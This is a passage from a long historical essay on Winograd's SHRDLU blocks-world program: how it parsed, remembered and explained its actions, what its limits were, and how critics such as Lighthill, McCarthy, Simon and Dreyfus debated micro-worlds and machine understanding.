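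Partway through the dialogue, the user asks the program for a stack made of the two red blocks and a third object, which can be a green cube or a pyramid. Later the user asks when it picked up the green pyramid, and it answers that this was while it was building that stack. The user then asks why, and keeps asking. From the answers, the relevant part of the record must have looked like this, with each goal serving the one above it:

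- Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
  - Put the red cube on the green cube
    - Clear off the red cube
      - Get rid of the green pyramid

The program answers the first "why?" with "TO GET RID OF IT", the goal at the bottom of the record. With each further question, it moves up one line and turns the goal there into an English phrase. The fifth "why?" takes it past the top of the record to the special symbol, and it answers "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO." The program has no goals above the user's request, so a series of such questions always ends with that answer.

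To answer "how did you do it?", the program moved down instead and listed the goals that the stacking procedure had called directly: putting the red block on the table, the green cube on the red block and the red cube on the green one, and letting go each time. It did not mention clearing off the red cube, which was a level further down.

When the program moved an object as part of a larger task, it did not record picking the object up as a separate event. If the user asked whether it had ever picked up that object, it looked for a time when it had put the object somewhere, since it must have picked it up first. It also kept a list of every movement and where each object ended up, which let it work out what the scene had looked like earlier. When the user asserted that five blocks had been to the left of the box at a certain point, the program replied that there had been only four and listed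 them.

SHRDLU could also handle questions with false assumptions. The user names the biggest block "superblock" and asks, "why did you drop it?" The program finds no such event in its record and replies that it cannot explain a non-existent event. This reply is safe only because the record was complete, since nothing could have happened to the block unless the program had moved it.

In its answers, the program named an object by its basic noun, adding a size and a colour if necessary. Its memory contained (IS B1 BLOCK) rather than (BLOCK B1) because IS marked "block" as the noun to use, so that the program would not call B1 "a red". A description such as "a large green cube" was normally enough. But when the user asked which cube was sitting on the table, the program had to pick out a single cube, and it answered "THE LARGE GREEN ONE WHICH SUPPORTS THE RED PYRAMID".

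### How the program read a sentence

The grammar contained a separate program for each kind of unit, such as a clause or a *noun group* (a phrase built around a noun, such as "a big red block"). The program for noun groups looked for a word like "the" or "a", then numbers and adjectives, then the noun, and finally any further description of it, such as "which supports a pyramid". If that description contained another noun group, such as "a pyramid", the program called itself.

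Some words had their own grammatical procedures. When the parser reached "and", it ran a procedure that looked for another unit like the one it had just found. In Winograd's example "The giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the last unit before "and" is the noun "apples", and the procedure finds a second noun. In "The giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", the next word after "and" is a verb, so the procedure tries larger units until it finds that "drank the vodka" matches "ate the apples".

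The parser also labelled each unit with *features*, an idea Winograd took from the British linguist M. A. K. Halliday. A clause could have the feature "imperative" or "question". The semantic routines could then look up the feature they needed and ignore the details of word order. Features described a sentence's form, which does not always match its purpose. The request to stack up the red blocks begins with "will you please" and has the form of a question, but the program carried it out as a command.

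SHRDLU's semantic routines ran while the parser was still working through the sentence. In his thesis, Winograd compared "He gave the house plants to charity" with "He gave the boy plants to water". People don't take "boy plants" to be a kind of plant, because the phrase makes no sense, so they group the words differently. SHRDLU did something similar in two stages. As soon as the parser had found a noun and its adjectives, a semantic routine checked whether they could go together. Once a noun group beginning with "the" was complete, a second routine searched the scene for the object it described.

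The second check settles the meaning of "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence could mean that there is a blue pyramid on a block, and that it should go into the box. It could also mean that there is a block in the box, and that the blue pyramid should go on top of it. Winograd described how the program chose:

1. After "put", the parser looks for a noun group that names the thing to move. Its first candidate is "the blue pyramid on the block".
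2. The semantic routines translate the candidate into goals. The object must be a pyramid, it must be blue, and it must be on the block.
3. Because the phrase begins with "the", the deductive system searches the memory for an object that satisfies these goals. It finds none, since the blue pyramid is not on a block.
4. The parser drops this candidate and tries "the blue pyramid" by itself. This time the search succeeds.
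5. The parser takes the remaining words, "on the block in the box", as a single phrase that says where to put the pyramid. There is one block in the box, so the program has a definite place.
6. The program sets up the goal of putting the pyramid on that block, and the procedures for actions do the rest.

The grammar allows both readings. If the blue pyramid had been standing on the block in question, the first candidate would have passed the check, and the program would have put the pyramid in the box. The program could rely on a failed search because its memory contained every object. A person asked to put the blue cup on the shelf in the cupboard may not have seen the cup yet, so a failed search would be no reason to parse the sentence differently.

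Winograd reported that syntactic and semantic information together usually guided the parser in the right direction, so that it seldom had to back up.

### Words as programs

The dictionary listed each word's grammatical features and definition. The definition was a program too, though for an ordinary noun or verb it looked like a short list. The entry for "cube" contained goals that required a block with equal dimensions, and two *semantic markers* that identified a cube as rectangular and as something the hand could pick up.

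Semantic markers were rough categories, such as "physical object" or "animate", that let the program rule out a combination of words without searching the scene. When the user asked "can the table pick up blocks?", the program answered "NO" because "pick up" needed an animate subject and the table was marked as inanimate.

Markers also helped the program choose between meanings of a word, such as the two it had for "contain". If the subject was a container and the object was a physical thing, as in "The box contains three pyramids", the program used the relation CONTAIN. If the subject was a *construct*, such as a stack, a pile or a row, it used PART-OF, because a cube in a stack is part of the stack. A larger dictionary would also need separate meanings for a letter that contains a threat and for firefighters who contain a blaze. SHRDLU could do without these because its users could talk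 only about the objects on its table.

Without such a filter, the number of readings would multiply. In Winograd's example, "green" can mean the colour, "unripe" or "inexperienced", and "ball" can mean a toy or a party. "The green ball" then has six possible readings, but the markers agree in only one. If four words in a sentence had three meanings each, there would be 81 combinations. SHRDLU discarded the incompatible ones phrase by phrase instead of waiting until the end of the sentence.

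Some of the definitions were very simple. Winograd knew that "big" is relative, since a big flea is smaller than a little elephant, and his system allowed the definition of an adjective to depend on the noun. But the dictionary entry for "big" compared the object with a fixed size of 200 by 200 by 200 units, which was good enough for a table of toy blocks of roughly similar sizes. The entry for "nice" defined a thing as nice if the user liked it.

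Other definitions needed more than a list. The definition of "pick up" had to check whether the object was singular or plural. If it was singular, the arm grasped the object and raised it. But if the user typed "Pick up all of your toys", the program interpreted "pick up" as "put away" and packed them all into the box.

To interpret words such as "one", "the" and "it", SHRDLU ran procedures that looked back at the conversation. In "a big red block and a little one", "a little one" means a little red block, so the procedure for "one" had to keep "red" but drop "big", which contrasts with "little". The procedure also worked across sentences. When the user asked whether there was a large block behind a pyramid and then typed "put a small one onto the green cube which supports a pyramid", SHRDLU took "a small one" to mean a small block.

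The word "the" normally required SHRDLU to find exactly one object. If several objects fitted the description, the program looked for the one that it or the user had mentioned most recently, as it did with "the pyramid".

The word "it" could often refer to several things. When the user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", "it" could mean either block. SHRDLU used rules of thumb to choose, and here it picked the taller block and printed a message stating this assumption.

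One of these rules depended on what the user already knew. Suppose a user asks "Is there a green block on a table?" and then "What color is it?" The second question must be about the table, since the user has just called the block green. SHRDLU checked whether the user could have answered a question from their own previous sentence, and if so, it looked for another meaning.

When SHRDLU's rules could not resolve an ambiguity, the program asked the user which meaning was intended. For example, when the user typed "how many things are on top of green cubes?", it offered a choice between things directly on the surface and things anywhere above it. Winograd had stored these two descriptions with the definition of "on".

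The scene made all of these procedures easier to write. It contained only about ten things to refer to, and the user could see all of them on the screen. The program rarely had more than a few candidates to choose from, and it already had the facts it needed to compare them.

### How SHRDLU learned the word "steeple"

Near the end of the dialogue, the user starts to type "does a steeple", and the program interrupts because "steeple" is not in its dictionary. The user then explains that a "steeple" is a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid. The program recognizes this as a definition because "steeple" is in quotation marks.

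The semantic routines translated the description as they would any other noun group. A stack is a construct, so they used the PART-OF sense of "contains". The program then added the result to the dictionary, in the same form as the words Winograd had defined.

The user asks whether there are any steeples. The program searches for anything that fits the new definition and finds nothing. When the user types "build one", the program takes "one" to mean a steeple and uses the same definition to plan how to build it. The arm clears one of the large green cubes by removing the red cube and two pyramids. It then stacks the two green cubes and the tall red pyramid.

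The user never said that the pyramid should go on top of the steeple. According to Winograd's list of commands, the stacking procedure arranged objects in order of size, and SHRDLU probably got the shape right because of this rule, which had nothing to do with steeples.

SHRDLU could learn this word from a single sentence because its dictionary already had every other word in the definition and it already had procedures for building stacks. The new word named a combination of concepts the program already had. A word for a new kind of relation would have been harder to add. Minsky and Papert expected that even "next to" would need its own procedures, which a user could not supply by typing a definition in English.

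### Why SHRDLU could not stack two pyramids

SHRDLU answers four inputs in a row about what can be done, and gets each answer in a different way. When the user asks whether the table can pick up blocks, it answers "NO" based on the semantic markers. When asked whether a block can support a pyramid, it answers "YES" because it finds an example in the scene. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answers "I DON'T KNOW" because there is no example on the table and it cannot examine its own procedures, even though these determine what it can build. The user then tells it to stack up two pyramids, and it replies "I CAN'T".

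Winograd's only comment on this reply was that the robot "tries and fails". The procedures in his thesis suggest what this involved. To put one object on another, the program looked for enough free space on top of the lower one. If there wasn't enough, it tried to make room by moving other things away. The PUT procedure then checked that the chosen place was clear and that there was something to support the object. The memory listed the shape of every pyramid as POINTED, so one of these checks presumably ruled out putting anything on top of a pyramid. The goal failed because the program had no other method to try.

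On this account, the robot "tried" only in the sense that the program searched for a plan. The arm would not have moved, because it started only once the plan was complete.

SHRDLU had rules about where an object could go, and these took the place of gravity. Objects had no weight and could not slide or topple. An object could not fall from the hand, because the procedure for letting go failed unless there was something underneath. Winograd wrote in his thesis that he had not tried to simulate a robot in physical detail, and that he designed the model mainly to give the system a world to talk about. Some modern retellings say that this world had a simple physics which made badly placed blocks fall over, but the thesis does not describe one.

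Unlike a person, SHRDLU apparently learned nothing about pyramids from failing to balance one on another. A procedure saved an event only when it finished successfully, so a failed plan left no record. If the user had asked again whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program would probably have given the same answer, "I DON'T KNOW."

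## What could SHRDLU not do, and what did Winograd conclude?

SHRDLU's supporters were the first to describe its limits in print. When Minsky and Papert published the dialogue in 1970, they warned that its vocabulary and subject were narrow and that it "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation". They repeated the warning after the dialogue and added, as an example, that SHRDLU seemed to understand geometry well but could not discuss how the objects' faces and edges were related.

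SHRDLU's list of facts had no entries for the faces and edges of its blocks. Users could see on the screen where two faces met and might naturally ask about it. They could therefore go beyond what the program covered while still talking only about blocks.

### A program built to be shown

Winograd revised the dialogue between publications. In the 1970 version, the user tells the program that the blue pyramid is nice, and that he likes blocks that are not red but doesn't like anything that supports a pyramid. In the 1973 version, the user calls the pyramid "mine" and talks about what he owns instead of what he likes. When he then asks about the box and its contents, the program gives the same answers in both versions. It excludes the box because the box supports a pyramid, and includes the blue block and blue pyramid inside it.

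Winograd could swap "like" and "own" because SHRDLU had almost no information about either beyond what the user had just typed. Minsky and Papert made the same point about "like" in a note beside the dialogue. The program handled the logic of the sentences correctly, but the same logic would have worked with almost any verb.

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, which the historian Arthur Norberg conducted for the Charles Babbage Institute in December 1991, Winograd said he had "very carefully worked through" the dialogue, line by line. If someone typed a different question, there was "some probability" that the program would answer it, and it probably would if the question was close to one in the dialogue in both form and content. But he had never tried to get SHRDLU to the point where he could hand it to somebody who wanted to move blocks around.

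Winograd said nobody had pressured him to do so, because what mattered was having something to demonstrate. He compared this with a saying at MIT's Media Lab, "demo or die", and thought artificial intelligence had suffered a lot from the same attitude. He said it led to "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in the demonstration but lacked enough structure to work more generally. The term comes from the sham settlements that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

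This criticism is serious, but he was not admitting that SHRDLU was faked. The program really did parse the sentences, search its memory and plan the movements, and its grammar covered many sentences that are not in the dialogue. However, the dialogue cannot show how often the program would have failed with a first-time user.

The atmosphere in the laboratory probably contributed to this. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), conducted in February 2000, Winograd compared the MIT of his student days to a gold rush. People built things to see what they would do, and then built more. The laboratory most respected virtuoso programmers. Winograd also said that Minsky had suggested he work on children's stories, but he wanted something more concrete. Others in the laboratory were already moving real blocks, so he and Minsky settled on a program that talked about moving blocks.

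At a lunar science conference in Houston in January 1971, William Woods let geologists type their own questions into LUNAR, his program for answering questions about moon rocks. Winograd never tested SHRDLU this way. By Woods's count, the geologists entered 111 requests and LUNAR answered 78 per cent satisfactorily. Another 12 per cent failed because of small, easily corrected errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries. The last 10 per cent failed because the program could not parse or interpret the question.

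LUNAR had an easier task than SHRDLU in some ways. Winograd described it in his 1974 lectures as a translator from English into a query language for a large database. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks and get "8.45569 percent", or ask how many breccias (rocks made of broken fragments) contained the mineral olivine and follow up with "What are they?" The database covered many samples but held only a few kinds of information about each one. LUNAR could not accept new facts in English, and it had no arm to move or actions to explain.

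The geologists also knew roughly what the database contained, so they were unlikely to ask about anything else. Woods's figures are therefore weak evidence of how well LUNAR could handle English in general. But they measure how well it did with people who wanted answers and had not helped write the program. Winograd's dialogue gives no comparable number for SHRDLU.

### The broken Coke bottle

In his 1973 paper, Winograd described two basic shortcomings that more vocabulary would not have fixed. One was how SHRDLU's parts worked together. They all ran while the program read a sentence, but the parser was in charge and called the others when it had found a suitable piece of structure.

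People seem to be more flexible. Winograd pointed out that the list "skid, crash, hospital" suggests a definite series of events, although it has almost no grammar. But the words in "Then the other one did the same thing to it" mean very little individually, so a listener has to rely on the grammar. A listener uses whatever is most helpful at the time. SHRDLU always needed a grammatical unit before it could look for a meaning, so it presumably could have done nothing with the three words about the accident, even if all of them were in its dictionary. Winograd wanted several processes to cooperate with none of them in control, and he wrote that much remained to be done before anyone knew how to program this.

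SHRDLU's other shortcoming was that it took almost no account of the person it was talking to. Winograd's example was the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" could mean the bottle or the table, and the usual rules about grammar and categories of objects slightly favour the bottle.

Now suppose that the speaker first asks, "Where is the tool box?" The table must have broken, because nothing in a tool box will help to fix a Coke bottle, and nobody would be likely to try. If the speaker asks for the furniture polish instead, it was the bottle. The sentence about the accident is the same in both cases, and a listener can find the right meaning of "it" only by working out why the speaker wants the tool box or the polish. For the polish, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

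1. The speaker has asked for furniture polish, and the sentence about the bottle is probably there to explain why.
2. If the table had just broken, it would be silly to polish it.
3. If the bottle broke, the Coke inside it spilled on the table.
4. Coke can damage the surface of a table, and polish might help with this.
5. So "it" is the bottle.

None of these steps is difficult, but they draw on facts about liquids, furniture and repairs, and on the assumption that people say things for a reason. Winograd also considered a more complicated story, in which the speaker broke the table, mended it, and now wants polish to cover the marks. A listener rules this out because the speaker would almost certainly have mentioned the repair. So the listener also has to consider what the speaker would have said if that story were true.

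A program with SHRDLU's rules for pronouns would probably choose the bottle both times and be right about the polish only by luck. SHRDLU had its rule about questions the user could already have answered, but Winograd called this a "very primitive model" of what the speaker knew. He said his rules dealt with only the tiniest bit of the knowledge a realistic program would need.

Winograd thought the problem extended beyond pronouns. People use the same kind of reasoning to choose between grammatical structures and between meanings of a word. They can also suspend it, as when a listener who hears "I just had the craziest dream" stops expecting tables and bottles to behave normally. SHRDLU's semantic markers, which ruled out combinations such as a table picking up a block, could not be switched off.

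Earlier in the same paper, Winograd was more hopeful about what a small domain could include. In one of his examples, Sam and Bill hope to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because, by custom, the person who invites someone to the movies pays. Winograd wrote that by choosing a tiny part of the world, he could give the computer deep knowledge of it, including the equivalent of knowing who pays for a movie.

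SHRDLU could choose between two readings of a sentence by looking up a fact about its world, such as where the blue pyramid stood. It could not look up why a user wanted something, but it hardly ever needed to, because any command about the blocks was a complete request in itself. The Coke bottle example shows that in ordinary conversation, the meaning of a sentence often depends on why the speaker wants something. SHRDLU could do without this information because of the subject Winograd had chosen, so making it better at talking about blocks would not have helped much with ordinary conversation.

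### How others received the program

SHRDLU strongly impressed other AI researchers, many of whom saw it as a sign of progress to come, but people outside the field were harder to convince.

Brian Flowers headed the Science Research Council, Britain's main source of money for university research. He asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who had built up Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, described Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* as a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics who had recently become interested in biology. Lighthill said in *Artificial Intelligence* that he was giving a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey with replies from four other scientists in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and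 colleagues.

Lighthill found the record slightly encouraging for programs that worked in a very specialised domain and made full use of what people knew about it. He found it wholly discouraging for general-purpose problem-solving programs, partly because the number of possibilities they have to search grows so rapidly.

Minsky and Papert could have accepted much of this. They had made the same complaint about theorem provers, and SHRDLU was a specialised program full of hand-written knowledge. But they expected to reach general intelligence by joining micro-worlds together, and even an impressive success in one narrow domain was no evidence that this would work. McCarthy thought Lighthill had misunderstood the field by dividing it into practical automation, brain research and robot building. This left out what McCarthy considered its real subject, the study of intelligence for its own sake.

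At MIT, Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky were openly hostile to each other. Winograd told Vendelø that if he met Chomsky's students at a party and mentioned where he worked, they would turn around and walk away. He also said Minsky wanted him to show that the laboratory's students could do better linguistics than Chomsky's.

Dresher and Hornstein (1976), in *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence*, argued that the artificial intelligence research of the time did not address the essential questions about how language works, and gave no grounds for claiming that people's minds worked like the programs. For linguists in Chomsky's tradition, the essential questions are what all human languages have in common and how a child learns one. A program that handles many English sentences may not help to answer either.

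Winograd thought that writing a grammar as a program could explain some things about English. You can turn "I saw Ed with Steve" into the question "Whom did you see Ed with?", but you can't turn "I saw Ed and Steve" into "Whom did you see Ed and?" Nothing follows "and" in the bad question, so SHRDLU's procedure for finding a matching unit can't find one. Winograd called this "a sort of explanation".

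It is appealing, but it depends on how Winograd chose to write the procedure. Another programmer could have allowed the second unit to be missing, just as SHRDLU's grammar allowed the noun after "with" to be missing. The program does not explain why English speakers have the first kind of procedure in their heads and not the second, which is what a linguist would want to know.

Winograd replied in the same journal in 1977, arguing that Dresher and Hornstein had assumed their own school's view of the science of language, and that one could also study language scientifically as a process of communication. This is a fair defence of his subject, but it made the weakness he had described in 1973 more important, since a theory of communication needs an account of the speaker.

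### From SHRDLU to Flores

In 1973 Winograd presented SHRDLU's shortcomings as problems for the next program to solve. In his Tokyo lectures of March 1974, he was still looking for better ways to represent knowledge in a computer, and he used one lecture to sketch a new formalism that would combine the advantages of earlier ones. He said that researchers had mostly stopped building complete systems and were working on separate components, which they hoped to combine later. His publications from the time do not support the claim, sometimes made, that he saw SHRDLU as a dead end as soon as he had finished it.

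Winograd continued this research at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Ringle, in *What Can Philosophy Contribute to the Study of Natural Language Processing?*, named a 1980 paper of Winograd's as one that acknowledged the positive influence of philosophical criticism. Winograd later credited his complete change of direction to conversations with one of the critics, Hubert Dreyfus. Winograd also planned a series of books about language and computers, but published only the volume on syntax.

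The other main influence was Fernando Flores, who had been economics minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. After the coup of 1973, the new regime imprisoned him for three years and agreed to release him only if he had a job abroad. Two professors in Stanford's computer science department created one for him. Winograd had never heard of Flores until another Chilean scientist asked about him at a meeting. Winograd and Flores began talking about philosophy and decided to write a paper, which turned into a monograph and then a book.

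Flores and Winograd (1986) presented *Understanding Computers and Cognition* as a book about the design of computer technology, though it deals at length with the philosophy of language and with human existence. They rejected the ideas that thinking consists of manipulating representations of the world and that one can state a sentence's meaning without considering who is talking and why.

In one of Winograd and Flores's examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes, and when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true if "water" means the chemical substance. It is useless to a thirsty person, though it might help someone who wanted to know why things in the refrigerator were getting damp. A dictionary could list "water for drinking" as a separate meaning, much as SHRDLU had two meanings for "contain".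 But they thought people's purposes vary too much for any list made in advance to cover them.

In 1973, Winograd wrote that basic ideas of programming, such as procedures and recursion, "are central to all cognitive processes". SHRDLU could be a theory of how people understand language, as well as a useful program, only if this belief was true. By 2000, Winograd had given it up. He told Vendelø that year that he disagreed with Minsky's faith that the intelligence of living things is very similar in nature to the programs that researchers write.

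Winograd's 1973 paper already contained some of his later view. He wrote that a speaker's words set off processes in the listener, who may do something quite different from what the speaker intended, and that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the others. *On understanding computers and cognition*, a reply to reviewers that he and Flores published in 1987, similarly says that language evokes an understanding that depends on the listener's background, rather than carrying information from one person to another. They thought this explained why reviewers had read the same book so differently. By then, however, Winograd no longer expected to write the listener's understanding as a set of procedures.

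### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy had objected to these ideas before the book came out. In January 1983 he annotated a translation of an interview with Winograd, Le Monde's *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), and saved it in a file for his colleagues at Stanford. Winograd's answers may have been translated from English into French and back, so their exact wording may not be reliable.

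In the interview, Winograd said that a computer would never be able to handle every unforeseen situation because it lacks the "spontaneous, adaptive aptitude" of the brain. McCarthy wrote that he fundamentally disagreed, because anything can look spontaneous to somebody who doesn't understand how it works. He argued that a programmer doesn't have to foresee each situation in detail, only generally enough for the program to react to new ones. Another colleague added that people often adapt badly too, especially under stress.

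SHRDLU offers some support for both McCarthy and Winograd. It could build a steeple although Winograd had written no procedure for steeples, which is the kind of generality McCarthy had in mind. But Winograd told *Le Monde* that a program's initial structure determines the "family" of things it can become, and SHRDLU's family did not include even a bridge with two supports. They therefore disagree about how general a starting structure people can design, and Winograd's "never" goes well beyond what one program from 1970 could establish.

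Winograd and McCarthy also disagreed about promises. Winograd had come to think, largely because of Flores, that language is a form of action. If I say "I will come tomorrow", I change the situation between us as well as describe what I expect to do. He argued that a computer cannot do this because it is not a member of society. McCarthy answered that a computer might be capable of keeping promises, then corrected this, with some irony, to "capable of doing what it said it would do".

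McCarthy is right that a program can do what it has announced, and for many purposes this is all the user needs. But when a person breaks a promise, other people can hold that person responsible. Winograd told *Le Monde* that if a computer makes a decision, the people who programmed it or accepted its output remain responsible. One can agree with Winograd and still think a program could understand what a promise is.

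McCarthy's most practical objection was about background knowledge. Winograd said that a programmer would have to include the cultural context in which people speak. McCarthy asked, "How about ordinary facts as SHRDLU did?" He thought "cultural context" was a fancy name for more facts of the kind Winograd had already written down. He wrote of Winograd's book with Flores, "Oh, what fun there will be in taking this book apart!", and predicted that it would be very fashionable.

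### What Winograd still believed

Winograd moved away from artificial intelligence gradually. He told Vendelø that for about five years he had no name for what he was doing, because he had left the field and was writing philosophy without being a philosopher. Graduate students in computer science also needed something more concrete to work on. He settled on human-computer interaction, the study of how to design computers that people can use well.

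Looking back, Winograd thought he had always been trying to make computers easier to use, which was one of his reasons for working on language. He had since realised that this was a different problem from making computers use ordinary language. He could use what he had learned about people to design computers that suited them, instead of trying to duplicate people in a machine.

In 2000 Winograd said that artificial intelligence would happen but that researchers were missing some of the basic science, and he expected it to come from another ten to fifty years of work on real brains. He believed that thinking is a purely mechanical process and that the molecules in the brain can explain everything that goes on in the mind. He doubted only that thinking about a dog means activating something like a computer's symbol for "dog".

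He also described a case in which people at MIT had misjudged what a task required. When he was a graduate student, researchers argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech, since many phrases sound alike and only the meaning tells them apart. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90 per cent accurate without such understanding, using statistics and large amounts of data. Nobody in the MIT laboratory had studied or even mentioned statistics in his day.

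## Why did Dreyfus say that a micro-world is not a world?

When Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* came out in January 1972, reviewers complained that it was already out of date because it dealt mostly with programs from before 1967. One reviewer, Bruce Buchanan, thought it dishonest to call the book a critique of artificial intelligence when it left out recent work on understanding language. People who made this complaint usually had in mind SHRDLU and Winston's program for learning what an arch is.

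Dreyfus replied in 1979 in a long introduction to the second edition of his book, and he kept that introduction in the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). His essay in Haugeland's anthology, *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), is largely the same text. He granted that SHRDLU was more general than STUDENT, but denied that it was a step towards everyday understanding, because he thought it succeeded only by leaving out what everyday understanding requires.

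### Blocks without a world

Dreyfus objected to the word "micro-world". He used "world" to mean the objects, purposes, skills and practices that give human activities their sense. A set of facts about blocks can make up a domain, but not a world. He wrote that blocks are part of a children's world, but that "there is no such thing as a blocks world".

Dreyfus took this idea from Heidegger's *Being and Time*. In Heidegger's best-known example, a hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for fastening boards, and the boards are for a house where people can shelter. If you knew a hammer's weight and shape but none of this, you would not know what a hammer is. Carpenters seldom think about these connections, but they rely on them all the time. Toy blocks similarly have a place in a child's life. A child may build a tower for the fun of knocking it down, or refuse to share the best block, but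 SHRDLU had no information about such things.

Dreyfus agreed that everyday life has specialised parts, such as business, mathematics and the theatre, and called them "sub-worlds". To follow a play, you have to know that an actor who falls down has not really died, and why the other characters would grieve a real death. A contract makes sense only to people who know about promises and cheating. Newcomers to the theatre or business already have most of this background and have to learn only what is special about the new activity.

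Minsky and Papert hoped to develop many micro-worlds and then join them. Dreyfus argued that if a micro-world were like the world of the theatre, it would already include everyday life, and nobody would need to join it to others to get there. But a micro-world leaves everyday life out, so he concluded that combining micro-worlds could never produce it.

This conclusion does not follow from his definition of a world, because micro-worlds could still be parts of a world, as bricks are parts of a house. Dreyfus also needed to show that the everyday background is not made of parts that one can describe separately. He accepted that physicists can study a simple, isolated system and add complications later, because all physical events presumably result from the same basic elements and laws. Minsky and Papert hoped to find similar "structural primitives" for everyday knowledge, but Dreyfus thought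 they had no reason to expect any.

Dreyfus found some evidence for this in Minsky and Papert's account of flattery. They had admitted that their small theory of flattery depended on a concept of purpose, and he found it surprising that they still thought they could separate flattery from the rest of human life. But a theory of flattery could refer to a theory of purposes, much as one of SHRDLU's procedures could call another. The important question is whether these references eventually end. Minsky and Papert believed that they would, and Dreyfus called this belief "totally unjustified". He was right that they hadn't proved it, but he hadn't disproved it either.

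### Who owns the blue pyramid?

When the user types "the blue pyramid is mine", SHRDLU replies "I UNDERSTAND" and stores the fact. When he then says what else he owns, SHRDLU turns the statement into two rules and uses them to work out that the box is not his.

Herbert Simon had helped write some of the first artificial intelligence programs, but even he denied that SHRDLU understood owning. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* (1977), he objected that it only checked whether an object had the label "owned". He thought that to understand what it means to own a box, a program would need to do the things that go with owning. For example, it might remember how it had acquired the box, check that it had a receipt, or respond differently when asked to move its own box than when asked to move somebody else's.

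Simon simplified a little, since SHRDLU based its answer about the box on a rule rather than a label. But the rule came only from what the user had just typed. Simon also thought that a program with real understanding would have to create its own representation of new information, and meanings to fit it, whereas Winograd had fixed SHRDLU's representation in advance.

Dreyfus called Simon's analysis excellent but thought it did not go far enough. He argued that even a program that passed all these tests would not understand owning unless it also understood that it could not own anything itself. Owning makes sense only within a community that practices it, and a computer is no more a member of that community than a table is.

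Both men wrote about what SHRDLU owns, but in the dialogue the owner is the user. A program that cannot own anything might still understand that the user owns a pyramid, just as a foreigner can understand an election without being able to vote in it. Dreyfus could reply that the foreigner grew up in a society with similar practices. But then the program would fail to understand because it lacks that background, rather than because it cannot own things. A programmer could easily add the fact that computers own nothing, but Dreyfus would presumably not count another stored fact as understanding.

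Simon's conditions have the advantage of being testable. For example, somebody could build a program, ask it to give the user's pyramid to a stranger, and see whether it checked with the user first. Dreyfus did not describe what a program would have to do to satisfy him. He also rejected the idea that each new program understands a little more than the last. He thought some words related to "understand", such as "answer", are all-or-nothing, so a program that does not know it has answered a question has not answered it even a little.

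### How Winston's program learned about arches

Patrick Winston's program, which he described in his 1970 thesis, learned a concept from a series of scenes made of blocks. It turned each scene into a *description*, a network of symbols for the objects, their properties and the relations between them. The teacher labelled the scene as an example of an arch or as a *near miss*, which is a scene that just fails to be an arch. The program compared the new description with its current model of an arch and changed the model to fit. A lesson went roughly like this:

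| Scene | Label | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a third lying across them | Arch | The description becomes the first model |
| The same blocks, with the third on the ground | Near miss | The uprights *must* support the top block |
| The first scene again, but with the uprights touching | Near miss | The uprights *must not* touch |
| A wedge lying across the uprights instead of a block | Arch | The top piece can be a block or a wedge |

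Near misses are useful because they differ from an arch in few ways. If the teacher had shown the program a single pyramid and said it was not an arch, the program would have had many differences to choose from. When the only important difference is that the uprights touch, the program can infer that an arch needs a gap between them.

Dreyfus objected that the program could learn like this only because Winston had already given it a list of the features that might matter, such as "left-of", "standing", "above" and "supported by". If we add touching, the program could make only 24 simple statements about three blocks. "Left-of", "above" and "supported by" each apply to six ordered pairs of blocks, which makes 18. Three pairs might touch and three blocks might stand, which adds six more.

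Any two things share an unlimited number of features outside such a list. Two arches may both be within a mile of a bakery, or both be older than the person looking at them. Dreyfus thought that learners first have to discover, through repeated experience, which features are worth considering. Winston had chosen the features himself, so Dreyfus wrote that the program, like every other micro-world program, left out "the very ability it is supposed to explain".

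Dreyfus also thought that the finished definition missed what arches are for. In everyday life, an arch is something you can walk through, or something that holds up a weight while leaving a space underneath. Winston himself pointed out that a flat rock can be a table to a hungry person, and proposed adding descriptions of actions such as walking and eating. Dreyfus replied that people know about walking because they have bodies, and he did not see how anyone could write this knowledge down as a feature.

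Winston, Minsky and Papert had good replies to this. Every learner has to start with something, and a baby's eyes and brain already make some features of a scene easier to notice than others. Winston also had not told the program which features on its list mattered for arches. The program learned this from the examples, and it could learn other concepts with the same list. Minsky and Papert held that thinking consists of using and changing symbolic descriptions. On this view, Winston had explained one part of learning, and somebody else could explain where the first descriptions come from.

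However, Winston also wrote that learning from examples, from instruction, by imitation and by reinforcement are all "much like one another", and he expected his work to have far-reaching implications. Minsky and Papert admitted that they were far from knowing how to design a powerful learning program, but thought that Winston's methods should take them a substantial part of the way. Dreyfus's objection is strong against these larger claims, because a program that depends on its programmer to choose the features cannot explain how a learner finds them, even if it chooses well among them afterwards.

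Dreyfus made a weaker argument from psychology. Eleanor Rosch had found that people judge whether something belongs to a category by comparing it with a typical member, rather than by checking a list of necessary conditions. This is evidence against Winston's definition of an arch as a description of how people think. But Dreyfus acknowledged that it does not rule out unconscious processes that use descriptions.

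### Papert's "budget of fallacies"

Dreyfus and the MIT laboratory had been arguing since the 1960s. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus first learned about artificial intelligence from his students at MIT, who told him it had made the philosophical theories he was teaching obsolete. Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus's early papers with a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He objected that people praised the papers because they liked the conclusions, without checking the arguments. He said he did not care whether Dreyfus believed that machines would ever play chess.

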